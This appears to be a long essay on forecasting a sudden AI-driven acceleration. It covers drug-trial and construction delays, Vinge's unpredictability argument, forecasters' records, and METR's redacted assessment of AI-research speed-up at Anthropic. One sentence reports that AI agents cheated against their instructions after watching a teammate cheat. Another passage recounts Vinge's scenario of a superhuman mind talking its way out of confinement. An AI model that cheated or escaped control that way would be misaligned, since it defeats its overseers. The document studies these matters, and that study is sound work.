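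Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, shows the limit. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), reports that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Even a superintelligent AI that designed the same drug in an afternoon would have had to wait for patients to take it and for doctors to observe the effects.

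Even if each drug still takes years to test, AI could increase the number approved each year. Suppose companies start 100 trials a year, each takes eight years, and one in ten produces an approved drug. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, approvals would rise from 10 a year to 50, but only after eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such delays would postpone the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it. To go much beyond 50 approvals a year, companies would need more trials, and so more patients, hospitals and regulators.

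Construction imposes shorter delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or high-technology factory takes one to three years, excluding permits, and note that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Energy is plentiful in principle, since people use only about 0.01% as much as reaches the Earth in sunlight. But increasing energy use a hundredfold with today's kind of solar panels would require about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated deposits. Miners could turn to poorer ores and engineers could find substitutes, but both would take time.

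### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. They expect especially slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and courts must establish that a system is safe before relying on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

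By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accepted much of the case for rapid progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they still see a "growing chasm" between work that a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

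They also still expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. A hospital that adopts an AI doctor has to decide who is responsible for errors, retrain its staff, change its records and persuade its insurer, and a better model does little to speed this up. But they do not treat such obstacles as permanent. In their example, clinical trials will hold up AI-designed drugs, so the next question is how to make trials faster. Their forecast therefore depends partly on reform, and institutions that reformed quickly would get the benefits sooner.

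The comparison with electricity is reasonable but may overstate the delay in adoption. Factories had to install new motors and rearrange their machines, whereas an AI worker can use the computers a firm already has. New firms could also build themselves around AI and take customers from slower ones, though this is harder in medicine or banking, where a newcomer needs a licence, than in advertising or software. AI companies can use new models in their own research immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

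### What current figures can settle

Official statistics show no transformation so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026, reported in Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This is faster than economists forecast for the rapid scenario, but it covers only one quarter, and part of it came from building data centres, which adds to GDP whether or not the AI they house turns out to be useful.

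The employment figures are hard to interpret too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their 2025 study. Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. They also cite evidence that wages in America's most exposed industries have not fallen. AI may be replacing beginners, but something else may also have reduced hiring in the same jobs.

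These results fit slow diffusion, but they would probably look much the same shortly before a jump. While people still do the slowest steps, better AI adds little to output. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, for about the first 75 years, a future where AI eventually automates everything is indistinguishable from one where it never does.

Early productivity figures can also be too low. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first invest in reorganisation and training that statisticians do not fully count. If a 100-person firm moves five people from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI, its measured productivity falls by about 5%, even if the redesign later doubles its output.

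A more informative test would be to track output per hour in industries where AI can already do whole jobs without human checks. If it were still growing by only about 2% a year five years later, that would be strong evidence for slow diffusion. If it were growing by 20% a year while the rest of the economy barely changed, the main uncertainty would be how soon AI could do the remaining jobs.

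## Judging what cannot be predicted about the resulting world

Growth models assume that relationships economists have measured in the past will still hold after a transition. Vinge argued in 1993 that we would have to discard our models at that point. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After the transition, minds better than ours will shape events.
2. To predict what such a mind will choose, we would need to be as able as it is.
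3. Our models of the world therefore stop working at the transition.

Vinge left the second premise mostly implicit and relied on an analogy. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran these simulations even faster would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. Drawing on his experience as a novelist, Vinge added that science-fiction writers could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future.

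At first, people would still own the chips, pass the laws and run most of the world's physical machinery, so better minds would not shape everything. Much also depends on how the new minds are better. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. A data-centre workforce of AGIs would start out close to the weak kind. An engineer could follow any of its designs given enough time, but might need a month to check one that the AGIs produced in an hour.

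Predicting an agent's exact choices requires ability equal to the agent's, unless the best choice is obvious. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. But a child can predict that a perfect player of noughts and crosses will block a row of two, and an AI that has to get a lorry across a river will presumably use the bridge.

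The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. Vinge himself made a prediction about superhuman minds when he argued that nobody could keep one locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the readers would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He was confident about the escape without specifying the advice.

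### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky explained this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster while a spectator who is bad at chess tries to guess each move. The spectator would make the same guess whichever of them was playing, so knowing that Kasparov is better helps only in predicting the result: the game will probably end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Against an opponent rated 800 Elo points lower, the odds on Kasparov would be about a hundred to one.

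Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. One commenter replied that this is not mysterious, since the same is true of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside.

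To make such a prediction, you have to know what the player wants and that the player is strong enough to get it. Both may be unknown for AI systems. Developers train a model rather than writing a goal into it, so they have to infer its aims from what it does, and those aims may differ from the ones they intended. In Vaid's experiments, for instance, many agents cheated despite their instructions after seeing a teammate cheat.

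Even when we know an AI's goal, we can predict only part of the result. If a company tells its AI workforce to increase profits, we can predict higher profits, but not what will happen to people's jobs and their government, which most people will care about more.

It may also be unclear who is stronger. If several companies or states have AI systems of similar ability, the outcome of a contest between them is uncertain, as it would be if Kasparov played himself. People and AI systems can also be hard to rank. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

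### Discoveries, their order, rivals and lasting choices

Nobody can know the content of a discovery beforehand, because knowing it would mean having made it. In 1925, a forecaster could have asked when an aeroplane would first cross the Pacific non-stop, but not when police would start using DNA fingerprints, since nobody knew what DNA was for.

People can name a discovery in advance without being able to describe it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it. Alpöge wrote that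 it contained far more mathematics than he had once imagined a proof would need, and that one of Claude's suggestions would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

The order in which discoveries arrive may matter as much as their content. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if every process sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But AI may speed up research much more than construction, which could put an attack ahead of its defence. Suppose a new biological weapon takes ten years of research, while the vaccine against it takes seven years of research and two years of factory construction. At today's pace, the vaccine is ready a year before the weapon. If research becomes ten times as fast and construction does not, the weapon arrives after one year and the vaccine after about two years and eight months. The change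 would help the defenders instead if only the weapon needed a factory.

Rivals also react to one another, and a forecaster has to predict each reaction. Someone with a 90% chance of predicting each response correctly has only a 35% chance of predicting ten in a row. Two governments might take years to exchange ten responses today but only weeks if their AI systems advised them daily. AI companies already react quickly. Alpöge's own timeline of the proof, described in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

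Fast reactions between armed states would be far more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

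Finally, some early choices would be hard to reverse, so accidents of timing could have lasting effects. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent seats created in 1945, partly because each holder can veto a change. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have set up the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. After a jump, similar decisions might concern who may claim resources in space or what rights digital minds should have. It is very hard to predict who will be in office in the month such a decision comes up. Once somebody has made it, though, that part of the future becomes easier to predict.

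### What forecasters have got wrong about AI

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

For AI, some of the best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

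| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters by more. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong, so the mistakes are not independent.

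The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median superforecaster said 0.32 million, but they removed 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little guidance about whose long-term views to trust.

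People who expect fast progress have predicted AI's test scores better than its effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. On the other three, they were seven points too high for programming, 13 points too low for computer use and 20 points too low for hacking. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

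The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

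The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% reliability is about a working week. If the horizon at 80% reliability is still around a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was in 2025, the best models have already reached about eight hours.

Forecasts about famous mathematical problems were wrong in a similar way, though the questions' detailed rules explain part of the error. In late 2025 the panel's median chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 was about 20%. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the institute awarding the prize waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the panel's question cannot resolve before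 late 2028. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), also required the AI to work independently. Its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

Metaculus forecasts for when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. After the proof, the market price of a bet that somebody would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the rise was an overreaction.

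### What these errors mean for a jump

Forecasters made these errors while AI was improving roughly in line with existing trends. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat a method that extended those trends. A jump would break the trends, so that method would fail when people most needed a forecast.

Forecasting errors would also build up faster. Suppose forecasters are typically wrong by a factor of two after a year, as they were about revenue, and AI then packs ten years of progress into one. The typical error after that year would be about ninefold if the errors for each year's worth of progress were independent, and about a thousandfold if they were all in the same direction.

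Forecasters have more often underestimated what AI can do, and have overestimated both physical technology and public concern. A planner might therefore expect new AI abilities to arrive earlier than the median forecast, and factories and political responses later. But this pattern comes from only a few dozen questions, and forecasters overestimated AI on the programming test.

AI might improve forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster says language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems already equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. He considers conditional questions an open challenge, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Planners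 need conditional forecasts most, because they want to know what difference their own actions would make. AI forecasters would presumably be better after a jump, but they would have to predict the choices of other systems as able as themselves, so they would also face Vinge's problem.

### What stays predictable

Some features of the world would limit AI systems however skilled they were, just as even a perfect chess player cannot checkmate with only a king. These limits would last for different lengths of time, and the periods below are rough judgements.

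| Feature | Predictable for | What could change it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Indefinitely | Finding that a supposed limit was wrong |
| Where chips and power are | One to three years | War or sabotage |
| Who owns them | Months to years | Theft, seizure or loss of control |
| What companies and governments want | Weeks to months | New leaders, new threats or AI advice |

No invention will get a radio signal to Mars in less than three minutes. But people can be wrong about where the limits are, as physicists were about superconductors before 1986.

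The number and location of chips and power stations are predictable because they take so long to build. A sudden improvement in software could get much more work out of the existing ones, but would not change which countries they are in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the research organisation RAND, counts trends in computing power and investment among the few inputs with real predictive value.

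Owners' aims will probably change fastest, but they matter a great deal at the start. If three companies own most of the suitable chips and all three are trying to automate AI research, the first large AI workforce will very probably belong to one of them and work on AI research. People can predict this, and start deciding who should supervise that workforce, without knowing what it will discover.

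### The objection that people have always coped

The results of earlier revolutions were also hard to foresee, and societies got through them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares seven upheavals, including the invention of writing, the Black Death, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons. It concludes that none was a true singularity, because people eventually brought each under control with new norms and institutions. Nuclear weapons, for example, put civilisation at risk, but most people's lives continued under deterrence and treaties.

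One reply is that "eventually" often meant a long time. Writing spread over centuries, and societies took decades to adapt to printing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the past century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration would leave roughly that little time to respond if people and parliaments did not speed up too.

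The claim that people coped with past upheavals is also true only of the survivors. Makrehchi's list includes the exchange of plants, animals and diseases that began when Europeans reached the Americas in 1492. He says states and markets absorbed it, but it killed most of the people already living there. And in none of the seven cases did institutions have to adapt to something more intelligent than the people running them.

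The historical record is good evidence that enough can be known for preparation to be of some use, but much weaker evidence that institutions would adapt in time. Makrehchi himself thinks AI carries some risk of a true singularity, and one of his tests for it is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

### Planning without a forecast

Planners can prepare without agreeing on which future is most likely. The RAND review compares AI with a possible war over Taiwan, for which governments prepare comprehensively even if they consider it unlikely. It recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to deal with. It also recommends making plans that can serve different aims, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks.

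Suppose a health ministry can build a cheap factory that makes one kind of vaccine, or a more expensive one that can switch between kinds. It scores the net benefit of each in three scenarios:

| Factory | Gradual progress | Fast continuous growth | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vaccine | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Switchable | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The cheap factory is better only if progress is gradual. Assuming the other two scenarios are equally likely, the ministry should build the cheap factory only if it thinks the probability of gradual progress is above 71%. An official who puts that probability at 30% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore agree on the switchable factory without settling their dispute.

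Choosing the switchable factory means giving up two points under gradual progress to keep options open. Other ways to make the same trade include signing short contracts instead of long ones and keeping enough staff who can still do essential work without AI. The ministry should also decide in advance what evidence would make it change plans, because it may have little time to argue about this later.

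Some preparations are useful in every scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools that help people make decisions together, removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI, and teaching decision-makers about an intelligence explosion before one starts. They also propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one group to seize control but would also create more sites to protect from theft, so its value depends more than that of the other proposals on which danger is greater.

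Keeping options open sometimes requires acting early, because some options expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of agreements to share power after AGI, which they think are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Countries have a reason to promise one another a share while they don't know which of them will lead, but the eventual leader may no longer have that reason.

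## Watching for a jump inside AI companies

Planners who know what evidence would change their plans also need to get it in time, and most of it would appear first inside AI companies. These companies use new models in their own research before selling them, and they can improve their software without any construction that outsiders could see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public test scores show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up work on its successor.

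Unreleased models can also change how a trend looks. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks including them also defeats an argument that could be made from the released models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace had not otherwise changed.

### Four things to watch

The share of research that AI does is the most direct sign of a stronger self-improvement loop, but only the company can measure it. Outsiders mostly hear how much of the code AI writes. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure has little room to rise, even if research changes completely, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

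It also matters whether a company counts steps or whole projects. If AI does nine of the ten steps in every project, it does 90% of the steps but completes no project alone. The share of projects that AI takes from idea to result is harder to inflate. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last steps are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

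Anyone can track how fast released models are improving, but only employees and invited evaluators can do so for unreleased ones. As with Mythos Preview, one company's models may improve faster partly because the company is catching up with its rivals.

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them between customers, experiments, training and AIs that do research. A company that suddenly moved chips from paying customers to research might have concluded that its models could use them well. At Google DeepMind, AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). But agents can waste chips, and extra chips can speed up research without help from AI.

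The last thing to watch is the gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one. Measuring this gap in months can be misleading. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a six-month delay puts the released model seven points behind. If the pace doubled, the same delay would put it 14 points behind. The gap can also widen for ordinary reasons, such as longer safety tests or too few chips to serve customers. A short gap is not necessarily reassuring, since OpenAI's mathematical model produced hundreds of results within 39 days of the start of its training.

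### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at these indicators so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

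METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so a model that never went on sale can be placed on the same timeline as the others.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade.

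| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models | 1.4 times | – |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

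METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its recent progress has sped up less than its scores suggest. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than other companies did, which would suggest that the other companies' scores are misleading.

A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, and a year at 1.4 times puts it about five months ahead. Both are far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump, and the lead built up gradually. At a constant 1.9 times the old pace, a ten-year lead would take about 11 years to build. The finding is important mainly because the pace might keep rising.

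*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

The result seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

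### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, for example, AI would have raised it by about 80% of its starting level. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

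Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. His objection concerns the computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

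software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Doubling both labour and chips doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Without extra chips, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. So if Anthropic expanded both together, the extra labour alone would have produced less than half of the gain.

AI may still be the reason the extra chips were worth buying, in which case it caused more of the acceleration than Tadepalli's accounting suggests. But if the faster pace depends on giving researchers ever more chips, it is more likely to stall when chips run short. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without knowing how Anthropic's computing power for research has grown.

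### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's account in October was very different. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

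Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on 29 November. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

Both accounts could be right. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, and without AI the company's progress would have slowed from 10 index points a year to 8. If AI makes research 25% more productive, progress stays at 10. AI would then be a major factor in the company's progress, yet the index would rise no faster than before. Google DeepMind may also have sped up since October, but a month is too short to tell.

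The October account is better evidence about pace, because it refers to an index with past values. Kavukcuoglu's remark is evidence that AI is useful in the company's research, but it doesn't show how fast progress is. More frequent model releases don't show that either, because a company can divide the same yearly progress among two models or eight. METR's finding may therefore not apply to the whole industry, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included all developers.

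### Why more code need not mean faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For instance, if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

The figure may still reflect a large increase in researchers' output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about lines of code is a strong one.

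Asking people how much faster they work has a similar problem. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If AI cuts the time needed to make a chart from ten hours to one, the task is ten times faster, but the gain in value is small if nobody needed the chart.

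Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a stricter test for a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic would have to value its AI systems exactly as much as having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached this level when staff first reported a fourfold gain.

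By October, employees were reporting far larger speedups. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast, partly because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips. Quick experiments may also yield nothing worth keeping. But being able to set them up faster does help. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more.

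Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from faster progress to the speed of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Ability grows through better software and more training chips. If each used to contribute half of the growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
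2. Better software needs both researchers and experiments. If these are equally important and the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged, research labour must speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the new pace going for several months, the required speed-up grows to perhaps 10 times.

She compares a tenfold speed-up to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This would help much more than having ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

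Her result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but both numbers are unreliable, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The second step also assumes that the number of chips for experiments kept growing at its earlier rate. If Anthropic increased it in proportion to research labour, as Tadepalli suspects, that step would require a speed-up of only 2 to 3 times. The same doubling of progress could therefore have come from very different amounts of help from AI.

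Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Judging whether it will compound would take at least two estimates of the pace, made some months apart. With a plausible range as wide as 1.3 to 3, the second would have to be much higher than the first to be convincing.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI abilities, includes a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its overall progress become twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of AI research rather than growth in chips or other inputs.

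Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but less than twofold. The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

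METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated how much acceleration was occurring.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already had. This is somewhat uncertain because the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Brinsa notes that progress at Anthropic may have been relatively slow for part of that time. If so, twice the baseline rate may be less than twice the fastest rate.

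A threshold of exactly two doesn't suit a quantity that METR can only estimate as between about 1.3 and 3, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the margin of error. A company could instead commit to act once it thinks the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above, say, 25%. Anthropic would probably have met that condition in August, because the central estimate was just below two and the uncertainty was large.

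The public learned of METR's doubts 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched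 his own.

Anthropic's reason is credible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to rivals and could intensify the race between them. But the secrecy means that outsiders can check the public test scores, the least important part of the case, much better than the rest. They have to take METR's word for the 80% and for the absence of bottlenecks.

Bot Mutiny reports some other limits on METR's independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but an evaluator that depends on a company's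 goodwill may lose the access it needs for further work if it publishes an unwelcome result.

### How monitoring fails

Some tests have become too easy for the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models were scoring at the top of its best task-based tests. Once every new model scores nearly full marks, a test can't distinguish a small improvement from a huge one. The same problem affects the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, so METR could be underestimating the latest progress.

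When tests stop working, companies tend to rely on their employees' opinions. For its February report, Anthropic asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon stand in for a junior researcher. METR (2026) found that the survey was poorly framed, with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

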